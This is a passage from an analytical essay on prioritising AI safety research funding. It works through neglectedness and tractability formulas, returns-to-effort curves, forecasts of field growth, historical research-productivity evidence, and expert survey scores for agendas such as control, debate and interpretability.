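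Researchers can use the same models to compare safety work aimed at different AI arrival dates. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute about two scenarios, one in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Their median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it. They expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work aimed at the later one. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, work aimed at the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at the early one.

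Only five people estimated the ratio of total effort, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Putting those extremes into the first model, with the other medians unchanged, gives results of 0.46 and 9.9, so disagreement about future effort is enough to reverse the conclusion.

### How much weight forecasts deserve

The argument for forecasting is that, in a growing field, most of the work that will matter may not have happened yet. At 21% annual growth, 85% of the total effort the steady agenda will have received ten years from now is still to come. A funder who ignores that work is implicitly making the implausible forecast that everybody else will stop.

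But the forecasts are poor, especially for single agendas. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical safety staff for 2025, while the later count found 604. That error is reasonable for a whole field over three years, and part of it may come from a wider list of organisations in the later count. Individual agendas are harder to forecast because they are much smaller and can gain or lose a whole team at once. Extrapolation also soon gives absurd results. After ten more years, the doubling agenda would have about 20,000 people, 34 times the entire technical field McAleese counted in 2025.

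Future funding is as hard to predict as future staffing. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that a further $40 billion a year for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic had gone public by late November. In October, before that listing, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely AI developers were to lose about 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the main safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could cut the field's budget, just as a successful listing could multiply it.

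Such a shock would affect every agenda, but it would still change the comparison between them. If it halved all new work over the next three years, the steady agenda would reach 160 person-years and the doubling agenda 180. The steady agenda's advantage would fall from 1.6 times to 1.1, because most of the doubling agenda's total is future work.

As is usual with an uncertain count x, the estimate should average 1/x over the possible futures instead of averaging x. An answer to the LessWrong forum question *how much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* gives an extreme case, with an even chance that the alignment field becomes 10,000 times larger and an even chance that it stays about the same size. Work done now keeps about half its value, since it counts fully if the field stays small. Dividing by the average size would wrongly cut its value about 5,000-fold.

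Suppose there is an even chance that the doubling agenda stops growing today and its staff stay at 20. Its total in three years would then be either 320 or 100, and the number to divide by is 152. That is below the steady agenda's 204, so the doubling agenda is again the better buy. The two agendas tie if the chance of stalling is 26%. The ranking from the deadline case therefore holds only if the funder is at least 74% confident that the doubling will continue (and treats the steady agenda's growth as certain), and few funders could honestly claim that much confidence about an agenda with 20 people.

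Adding up person-years also counts early and late work equally. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that specific research done long before a risk arrives could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it may address the wrong problem or duplicate work that would have happened anyway. But early work that improves a field's direction or helps it grow could be worth ten times as much. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring many people late can't fully replace starting early.

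Readers raised a similar objection to the interactive estimator in *how much does work in ai safety help the world*, which has users estimate how large the safety community will be when risky AI arrives. One reader thought present work would be the most valuable per person. Someone replying for the tool's makers called eventual size a convenient proxy and guessed that the error was less than a factor of ten. An error of up to tenfold may be tolerable when comparing alignment with a different cause, but tenfold is much larger than the gaps between the steady and doubling agendas.

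AI labour could make the forecasts even less reliable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, points out that once AI systems can do a research job, funders could pay for many copies at the same skill level without finding and recruiting people. Total effort before the deadline might then depend mainly on how long that period lasts and how much computing funders can buy, rather than on the number of human researchers. Forethought expects the period to be longer if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027. It therefore thinks researchers who can start immediately probably have the most influence in the earlier scenario, and money probably goes further in the later one.

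A short forecast is more useful than a long one to a funder choosing between agendas now. With a three-year horizon, the funder can ask the main teams about hiring plans and grants already agreed, then estimate how likely each agenda is to stall. If the deadline is less than about two years away, the doubling agenda is ahead even if its growth continues, so the funder's choice doesn't depend on the forecast.

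## Choosing a curve for returns to effort

The deadline calculations assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The basic formula, I × T ÷ R, holds for any curve, as long as someone has estimated T for the agenda at its present size. A funder makes the logarithmic assumption when using the same T at two different sizes. For example, a funder might assign a T of 10% to both a 5-person agenda and a 150-person agenda for lack of a better guess, or might keep an agenda's old T after it doubles in size.

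To make the assumption explicit, let marginal value fall with effort as R to the power −η. The exponent η (eta) is 0 if returns are linear, 0.5 if progress grows with the square root of effort, and 1 if it grows with the logarithm. T is then proportional to R to the power 1 − η, which is constant only when η is 1. Take the 150-person agenda, where doubling the effort should solve 10% of the problem, and ask what a doubling would have solved when it had only 15 people:

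| Returns | η | T with 15 people | Share solved by one more person, with 15 | Share solved by one more person, with 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1% | 0.067% | 0.067% |
| Square-root | 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.21% | 0.067% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 10% | 0.67% | 0.067% |

Dividing by headcount and leaving T unchanged is equivalent to choosing the bottom row. If two agendas differ only in size, the small one's thirtyfold advantage becomes 30 to the power η. That is 5.5 with square-root returns and 1 (no advantage) with linear returns.

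*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to building diminishing returns into the definitions. The author argues that including the proportional increase in effort adds no information, because it cancels out. He or she would rather fit a curve to each problem's history. If progress has grown as effort to the power 1 − η, the next unit of effort adds the difference between two successive values. With a power of 0.5, for instance, the 101st person adds √101 − √100, or about 0.05. The author admits that fitting the power is hard and doesn't try.

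A commenter defended the separate terms on the same grounds as Cotton-Barratt, and suggested switching to absolute terms for a problem nobody works on yet, where the proportional increase would be infinite. That seems enough to justify the definitions, but it gives no reason to think η is 1.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns on a single problem uses a model in which researchers solve the problem completely once total effort reaches its difficulty, D, and achieve nothing before that. The model assumes that nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this assumption, no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

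Beliefs this vague form a wide, fairly smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box running from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that the problem could plausibly take. This is a log-uniform distribution, on which every doubling between x and y is equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is the share of the box that lies below z:

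chance of success = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

If the problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 person-years, the chance of success is 25% by 100 person-years, 50% by 1,000 and 75% by 10,000. Each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points. The 30% test limits any doubling to about 9 points, because a doubling is three-tenths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

One more person-year adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success. In the example, that is 0.11 percentage points after 100 person-years and 0.011 percentage points after 1,000. Marginal value falls tenfold when effort rises tenfold, so η is 1.

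These are the chances as judged before any work began. A funder considering an agenda that hasn't succeeded yet also knows that D is greater than z. Cotton-Barratt therefore cuts off the part of the box below z and scales up the rest, which changes the marginal chance to 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). In the example, it becomes 0.14% after 100 failed person-years and 0.022% after 1,000. It now falls by a factor of 6.7, which corresponds to an average η of 0.82. The drop is smaller than before because failure has ruled out the easy possibilities and made each remaining one more likely.

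Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, a natural choice when nobody knows the scale of the answer. The marginal chance after failure is then α/z, and η is exactly 1. A larger α makes very hard problems less likely. The drawback is that using this distribution means assuming the problem is certainly solvable.

The flat box is a crude approximation, but in Cotton-Barratt's illustration it stays within about a factor of two of the smooth curve over the central range. That error is tolerable when staff estimates range from 10 to 100.

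### A field of many problems

An agenda such as sparse coding contains many separate problems, so its actual progress, not just its expected progress, can be roughly logarithmic. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally valuable. The easy group would take 10 person-years in total, the middle group 100 and the hard group 1,000, so each group would bring the same benefit as the one before for ten times the effort.

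Cotton-Barratt shows that this works for any field where difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with benefits. It also requires that no single discovery be worth far more than the rest, because otherwise progress would come in one jump. Researchers don't have to take the problems in order of difficulty. A similar argument applies if they know every problem's difficulty and benefit and always choose the best ratio of benefit to difficulty, because those ratios also span orders of magnitude.

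The harder case is a field where researchers know nothing about the problems and divide their effort equally among all the open ones. Cotton-Barratt simulated this in a spreadsheet, with equally valuable problems that were each 5% harder than the last. The results convert to η by dividing the logarithm of the fall in marginal value by the logarithm of the rise in effort:

| Simulated field | Rise in total effort | Marginal value falls by a factor of | η |
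|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems | 200 to 1,000 units | about 4 | 0.86 |
| 100 problems | 1,000 to 2,000 units | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 200 problems | 1,000 to 2,000 units | 1.9 | 0.93 |

The 0.49 comes from a field that is running out of problems. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the next problem becomes about three times as hard, but the number of problems sharing the effort falls from 42 to 19. Each new solution therefore takes only 1.4 times as much effort. With 200 problems, the field is further from running out, and returns are close to logarithmic.

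Cotton-Barratt suspects the slower decline is mostly an artefact, because in real fields more work usually raises more questions. That is plausible for alignment, where a new model or tool can create problems that nobody could have worked on before. But if many of the new questions are easy, returns will again diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

*Against neglectedness* also argues that a bigger problem has more sub-problems at every level of difficulty, so the easy ones last longer. In the thirty-problem field, returns are constant for the first 10 person-years, until the ten one-year problems run out. If the field had 1,000 one-year problems, returns would be constant for 1,000 person-years, which is more work than many alignment agendas have had. One of the people who developed 80,000 Hours' framework agreed in the comments that such effects probably narrow the gap between AI safety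 and climate change, but didn't think they reversed it.

### Evidence from past research

The best-known evidence for logarithmic returns is about science as a whole. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Exponential growth means that resources double at regular intervals, so each doubling brings the same number of discoveries, as logarithmic returns predict. Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithmic rule before coming across Rescher's work, so the rule wasn't built to fit this evidence.

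We can use the same reasoning to estimate η from history. When effort grows at a steady rate, η is roughly the yearly fall in output per researcher divided by the yearly growth in effort. If output is steady, as Rescher claims, the two are equal and η is 1. The result depends on which discoveries count as first-rate, though. Counting every published paper would probably give returns much closer to linear.

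Drug approvals look similar. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown about linearly with time, despite exponentially rising spending. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that research productivity, measured in new active ingredients, fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. η would be 1 if effort grew by 3.5% a year, and 0.7 if it grew by 5%. Cotton-Barratt accepts that running out of easy drugs may not explain the whole decline.

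Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity across the US economy, in several industries and in individual firms. For the whole economy, effective research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold, which implies an η of about 1.2. In computer chips, transistor density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady output from rising effort gives an η of 1. In a sample of 469 firms followed over three decades, effort rose 3.8-fold and productivity fell 9.2-fold, for an η of about 1.7, although a firm's sales growth can slow for reasons unrelated to its research.

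These estimates all treat an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short response to the study, asks why that should be the benchmark. The choice greatly affects the shape of the curve. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. Returns are logarithmic if progress is measured in doublings of density, but strongly increasing if it is measured in transistors per chip, because density grew roughly as the fifth power of effort.

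A funder therefore has to measure progress in the same unit as importance, which is the share of the problem's value achieved. In an interpretability agenda, for example, T should measure the share of a model's dangerous behaviour that researchers can detect, not the number of features a method extracts from the model. The number of features might grow exponentially while the detectable share grows slowly.

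*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), a review of the controversy, lists explanations for the decline in productivity other than the exhaustion of easy ideas. One is that newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, and another is that scientific institutions have ossified and ideas face too little competition. Ossification could lower productivity over time even if nobody added any effort. To the extent that it did, the historical figures overstate η, which should describe only how extra effort changes the value of the next unit.

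Young fields seem to follow a different curve. Roland Wagner-Döbler, in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's rule on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and confirmed it except in the disciplines' early phases. In those phases, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of all contributors, so four times as many people meant twice as many first-rate ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure a field's progress, so the estimate of η = 0.5 for new fields is weak, but it comes from the closest historical comparison for most alignment agendas.

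Productivity can even rise at first. Bloom and colleagues found that it increased substantially in both of their cancer series between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before falling. They suggest that ideas in some areas may become easier to find before they become harder.

### What mathematical conjectures add

Mathematics offers another test, because people record when conjectures are posed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* covers a set of conjectures drawn from Wikipedia. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the share still open, so mathematicians settled about 0.6% of the remaining conjectures each year. The number of mathematicians grew over the same period, so this constant yearly rate looks like logarithmic returns to effort.

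Cotton-Barratt's Pareto version fits closely. If total effort on each conjecture grew by 3% a year (an illustrative figure), α would be 0.2, and doubling the effort would settle about 13% of the conjectures still open.

However, linear returns would produce the same record if the number of open conjectures grew as fast as the number of mathematicians. Each conjecture would then have received the same attention every year, so a constant yearly rate of solution would mean a constant chance per unit of effort. Bergal's data contain no effort counts, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The sample is also biased, as Bergal points out, because people may remember conjectures for being solved or for being hard.

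AI systems ended the steady rate in 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

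The model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6%. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to settle that share. On the Pareto curve with α = 0.2, settling 6% of a set of open problems takes a 35% increase in all the effort ever spent on them. Three hours of computing per problem can be a 35% increase only if an hour of the model's work equals a very large amount of human work. So either the effective input jumped, or a curve fitted to people doesn't apply to machines. Either way, anyone who measured the input in years or in mathematicians would have predicted far too few solutions for 2026.

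The release doesn't give the returns curve for AI effort either. That would require the share of problems solved at several levels of computing, for example after one, three and ten hours each. The overall success rate of 9% can't replace a curve, because it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. An earlier announcement reported 45% for its model. For mathematical agendas such as heuristic explanations and agent foundations, this means a curve fitted to past headcounts could soon be useless, even if the headcounts are right.

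### Thresholds, set-up costs and linear tasks

*Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns hardly matter for "clustered value problems", where nearly all the value comes when the problem is completely solved. Its examples include eliminating an infectious disease, and building safe AI if any flaw in the design could still lead to catastrophe. If reaching the goal takes a fixed amount of work, someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour contributes equally.

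But Cotton-Barratt's single-problem model already assumes that all the value arrives at once, when effort reaches D, the amount of work the problem needs. It still gives logarithmic returns because nobody knows D. The objection is strong only when people have a good idea of how much work the problem needs.

Cotton-Barratt gives two examples of partial knowledge. In the first, a problem combines 1,000 units of predictable work with a part that could take anywhere from 1 to 100 units. Doubling total effort from 250 to 500 units would have no chance of finishing the job, whereas going from 1,001 to 1,100 would raise the chance of success from zero to 100%. In the second, researchers know a slow, repetitive method that is certain to work after 100,000 units, and they are looking for a quicker one. Returns are roughly logarithmic during the search, and the chance of success jumps sharply at 100,000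 units.

At the other end of the curve, when hardly anyone has started, extra effort can be worth more after the first few hires than before them because of the set-up work. *A cause can be too neglected* describes this work for animal-welfare issues such as the use of baitfish, which had almost nobody working on them. The first group has to build knowledge from scratch, train staff without mentors and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. The author considers this only a minor argument against new causes, partly because early work also reveals whether a cause is promising.

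One commenter replied that the framework already covers set-up costs, because they lower tractability at the current margin. The author agreed that the formula stays true by definition, but found it confusing for new causes and preferred to think directly about what a project could achieve. Another commenter proposed measuring the proportional increase for the whole investment being considered, instead of for one extra person or dollar. This is the most useful suggestion in the discussion for grants. For example, a new agenda might produce nothing from its first three person-years and two units of progress from each one after that, while an established agenda produces one unit per person-year throughout. A grant for one person-year would produce more on the established agenda. A grant for six would produce the same on either, and a grant for eight would produce ten units on the new agenda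 and eight on the established one.

*Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) studied German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns over some ranges of size and at least constant returns elsewhere. This suggests that some of the groups would have benefited from growing. The finding is about the size of teams, so it supports funding one viable team over spreading the same people across several agendas, but it doesn't show that a field with a hundred teams has increasing returns.

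Increasing returns can also come from outside the research itself. In Feng's example, investment in solar energy lowers its cost, the lower cost spreads adoption, and related industries adapt in ways that help solar further. An alignment agenda might have a milder version of this if its early work produces software that later teams can reuse.

Some work has no diminishing returns worth modelling. Cotton-Barratt contrasts research with tasks that repeat a known procedure, such as proofreading a 100,000-word book, where the work needed for one page is a good guide to the work needed for the next. Running an established safety test on each new model is probably similar. For such work, the funder should estimate absolute tractability, the share of the problem that a fixed addition would solve, and multiply it by importance. The number of people already doing the task matters only if they will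 finish it without help.

### Signs that point to a curve

The most direct check is an agenda's own record. Suppose yearly effort has risen from 10 people to 40, and the yearly number of comparably important results has risen from 6 to 12. Output per person has halved while effort has quadrupled, so η is about 0.5. Judging which results are comparably important is the least reliable step, and somebody outside the agenda should do it. A delay between work and results makes little difference if growth has been steady, but after a sudden hiring round the delay makes productivity look lower than it is.

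Most alignment agendas have too short a record for this, so the funder has to rely on rougher signs. The values of η below are judgements based on the models and evidence above:

| What the funder finds | Curve to use | η |
|---|---|---|
| Staff repeat a known task at a known cost | Linear | 0 |
| The projects waiting for staff look as good as the finished ones | Near-linear until the list runs out | 0 to 0.5 |
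| The agenda is young, and its researchers are still finding basic results | Square-root | 0.5 |
| There are many different problems, and recent results took far more work than equally important early ones | Logarithmic | 1 |
| There is one central problem, and experts disagree about its difficulty by factors of ten or more | Logarithmic in expectation | 0.8 to 1 |
| Nobody can start without a tool, a dataset or a minimum team | Increasing, then diminishing | No single value; estimate the whole grant |
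| New staff mostly repeat what existing teams are doing | Steeper than logarithmic | Above 1 |

An agenda can match several rows. Heuristic explanations is young and has about five researchers, which suggests an η of 0.5, but it has one central problem of very uncertain difficulty, which suggests an η near 1. It seems best to calculate with both values. If they give the same ranking, the funder can stop there. If they don't, asking the team what its next two hires would work on is probably more informative than refining η.

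When the staff estimate is a range, the count to divide by also depends on η. It equals the median × e^(−ησ²/2), which for guaranteed-safe AI gives 25 with logarithmic returns and 28 with square-root returns. This difference is small compared with η's direct effect on marginal value. A tenfold difference in size becomes a tenfold difference in marginal value with logarithmic returns and a 3.2-fold difference with square-root returns.

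## Scoring importance and tractability without counting effort twice

A returns curve shows how tractability changes as an agenda grows, but someone still has to supply a starting figure. 80,000 Hours defines T in terms of doubling the effort. A funder with a grant to make may find it more natural to estimate what another $10 million would solve. The funder has to divide an estimate for a doubling by the effort count, because doubling a larger agenda takes more people. An estimate for $10 million (the absolute tractability) already reflects the effort count, because the same money is a proportionally larger addition to a smaller agenda.

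The funder's two agendas, with 5 and 150 people, show the effect of dividing anyway. Both have an importance of 1,000 units, a T of 10% and logarithmic returns. The $10 million pays for 20 researchers for two years, at an assumed $250,000 a year each.

| | Small agenda | Large agenda | Small agenda's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current effort | 5 people | 150 people | |
| Doublings from 20 more people | 2.32 | 0.18 | |
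| Share solved by $10 million | 23% | 1.8% | 13 times |
| Value of the grant | 232 units | 18 units | 13 times |
| Share solved, wrongly divided by headcount | 4.6% | 0.012% | 386 times |

The grant is worth 13 times as much on the small agenda. This is less than the thirtyfold advantage for a single hire because most of the 20 researchers join the small agenda after it has already grown. Dividing by headcount again would wrongly multiply the result by another 30, giving 386.

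A funder who has only the $10 million answer can convert it to T by dividing it by the number of doublings the money buys. If an expert thinks $10 million would solve 5% of the large agenda's problem, and the money buys 0.18 doublings, T is 5% ÷ 0.18, or about 28%.

Importance and the share that more effort would solve must also refer to the same problem, either the original or what remains of it. Suppose researchers have already solved half of a problem that was worth 1,000 units, and doubling the effort would solve another tenth of the original. The gain is 100 units, whether calculated as 10% of the original 1,000 or 20% of the remaining 500. Multiplying the original 1,000 by 20% would give 200 units, twice the correct estimate.

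### An expert survey about $10 million

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, put a version of the $10 million question to researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They invited 515 experts, and 53 rated at least one of 105 technical areas. Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

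- Importance: resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million more over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers for each area and multiplied the two averages to get a score they call promise, which can't exceed 25. They dropped 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table gives the top five, followed by four areas close to agendas discussed earlier, with the number of ratings in brackets:

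| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
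| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The top five areas have only three to nine ratings each, so their order means little. All three people who rated the importance of forecasting emerging abilities gave it a 5. If one of them had chosen 4, that area would have dropped from first place to third. Respondents rated only areas they knew, so different people scored different areas, and some probably scored their own work. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or better on both questions.

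An average can also hide disagreement. Respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, which include guaranteed-safe AI, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points for importance and 1.7 for tractability. If half of them think $10 million would achieve a great deal and half think it would achieve nothing, the expected progress is half of what the first group expects. That could easily be more than respondents would expect from an area they all scored 3.

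The promise score already accounts for existing effort in principle, because the tractability statement is about additional money. Control has 1.6 times the promise of feature and circuit analysis. Dividing the two scores by the earlier counts for control (12) and reverse engineering (138) would raise that ratio to 18 by counting existing effort twice. But the survey questions didn't include how much each area already receives, so the ratings reflect existing effort only as far as the respondents knew about it.

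The fixed sum also affects the ranking. Access control, one way of protecting models from misuse and theft, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think it and several similar areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A funder with $100 million should therefore ask for scores based on that amount.

### Agreement scores are not amounts of value

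The ratio between two promise scores depends on how the surveyors numbered the answers. The highest-ranked area scores 4.6 times as much as the lowest, a branch of deep-learning theory. Numbering the same five answers 0 to 4 would raise that ratio to 9.8 and change some ranks. For example, preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers, now 58th, would fall behind the two areas just below it, embedded agency (the theory of agents that are part of their own environment) and feature and circuit analysis. If each step up either scale meant ten times as much value, the top area would be worth about 80,000 times as much as the bottom one. The answers give no reason to prefer one of these numberings over the others.

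The wording adds to the problem, because someone can strongly agree that an area would "significantly" reduce risk whether they expect a 2% reduction or a 40% one. A high score may therefore reflect confidence that the area would help more than the size of the reduction. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional, which seems right. The scores could help a funder draw up a shortlist, but they can't be used as I and T in the formula. To estimate those, the funder has to ask experts for percentages. Experts may be reluctant to give them, but even a percentage with a very wide range can be meaningfully multiplied.

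### A score that includes existing work

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, built existing effort into their score explicitly. Their agenda covers problems such as protecting models from theft and containing AI agents. Fourteen experts at a workshop rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others scored the effort each would take. Two researchers then searched public sources from about the past five years for work already under way. The methods appendix gives the formula:

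cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Effort" here means a project's difficulty, including how much coordination it needs, not the number of people working on it. For example, a hypothetical project with an importance of 30, a difficulty of 3 and four existing efforts scores 30 ÷ (3 × (4 + 1)), or 2.

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. Gekker and colleagues divide the value equally, so a newcomer joining three existing efforts gets credit for a quarter of it. This is correct if exactly one of the four will succeed and each is equally likely to be the one. If the efforts succeed or fail independently, a fourth effort could be worth more or less than a quarter of what a first effort is worth. With a 50% chance each, a first effort adds 50 percentage points to the chance of at least one success and a fourth adds about 6, or one-eighth as much.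 With a 10% chance each, the first adds 10 points and the fourth still adds 7.3. Dividing by the number of efforts therefore assumes a particular returns curve, much as using the same T at every size does.

The formula treats difficulty and existing work separately, but it could still count neglect twice. An expert might rate a project as easy because nobody has done the easy parts yet, and the formula would then raise the project's score again because it has no existing efforts.

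Gekker and colleagues also faced the numbering problem. They converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, following the descriptions in the raters' scoring guide. This scale improves on raw agreement scores by allowing for large differences in value, but it gives a single rater a lot of influence. If all 14 experts rate a project, one of them changing a 4 to a 5 raises its average by 6.4 points, which is more than the 5.9 points between first and fifth place on importance.

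The appendix lists both scores for 20 projects. The ranks below are among those 20:

| Project | Importance (rank) | Cost-effectiveness (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 (1) | 0.18 (12) |
| Confidential computing (hardware that protects models while they run) | 42.73 (4) | 0.02 (20) |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 (8) | 1.74 (2) |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 (16) | 1.27 (3) |
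| Hub for security guides and training materials | 8.75 (20) | 2.29 (1) |

The two rankings are almost opposites. The least important of the 20 projects is the most cost-effective. Of the ten most important projects, only assessment and auditing is also among the ten most cost-effective, and the other nine are the nine least cost-effective. The appendix counts two projects in both top tens, but its own scores place the second, a risk framework for AI agents, eleventh on importance. Selection exaggerates the contrast. The experts scored 68 projects, and the table includes only 20 that did well on at least one measure, so projects that did badly on both are missing.

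Most of the reversal comes from the denominator, which is difficulty multiplied by the number of efforts. The hub has a fifth of confidential computing's importance but more than 100 times its cost-effectiveness, so its denominator must be roughly 500 times smaller. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an announcement by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the agenda, describes the most cost-effective items as common tools that the field lacks. It also says that many of the most important projects are among the hardest.

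Gekker and colleagues warn that a public search misses confidential work in companies and government. Counting two hidden efforts would cut the score of a project with no known efforts by two-thirds, but the score of a project with 20 known efforts by less than a tenth. The formula also counts every qualifying effort equally, whatever its size, so a funder who has headcounts could improve on it.

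### How much tractability can vary

A funder could worry less about scoring T if it were nearly the same for every agenda. Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that T seldom varies by more than a factor of 100 among problems worth considering. 80,000 Hours' solvability scale covers a factor of 10,000.

Kwa starts from a typical problem, where doubling the resources solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, before people can expect to solve 10% of it. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. With 1,000 times the resources, for instance, humanity would have had a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, but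 important, neglected problems that easy are rare. T therefore mostly lies between 1% and 100%.

For whole causes, this is a reason to pay attention to neglectedness, since spending can differ between them by a factor of more than 1,000. The reason is weaker within alignment, where the counts worked out earlier run from 2.5 for heuristic explanations to 138 for reverse engineering, a factor of 55. A hundredfold range in T is wider than that, so a funder who gives every agenda a T of 10% may be ignoring the variable that matters most.

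Kwa assumes logarithmic returns, which one commenter called an ignorance prior, a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure. The commenter gave COVID vaccines as a case where people knew more. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million had no real chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that are unsolvable even in theory and for problems without a plan of attack, such as teleportation.

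Those exceptions matter here because some research agendas may have no route to success. In the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, where each doubling of effort is equally likely to bring the solution, T is 1 divided by the number of doublings that might still be needed. T falls below 1% only if the problem might need more than 100 further doublings, which is about 10 to the power 30 times the effort so far. No real research programme is that uncertain, so a funder who thinks an agenda's T is far below 1% almost always suspects that the method can't work.

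Heuristic explanations is a good test case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once divided its plan into three steps: formalising what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important model behaviours, and checking whether a given behaviour happens for the reason explained. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* reported some intuition for why the first and third should be possible, but "no simple intuitive story" for the second. David Matolcsi worked on the agenda for a little over a year and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he came away sceptical. But an ARC researcher wrote on its website that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022. The agenda also has an intermediate target that others can check. According to the review entry *Heuristic explanations*, ARC is looking for methods that predict properties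 of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on a sample of inputs.

A funder can include such doubts by multiplying the chance that a workable route exists by the share of the problem that a doubling would then solve. If the chance is 20% and the share is 10%, T is 2%, which is still within Kwa's range. With the same share, T drops below 1% only if the chance of a route is under 10%. From what ARC and Matolcsi have published, an outsider would find it hard to justify a chance that low, or one as high as 80%.

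Commenters on Kwa's post disagreed about a similar case, in which a student has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably still above 1%, because the student might find a trick. Another replied that it could be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones, but thought a whole academic field was less likely to get stuck like this because it can keep learning. On that view, a small group that has stopped finding new methods should get a lower T than a group of the same size that still has ideas to try.

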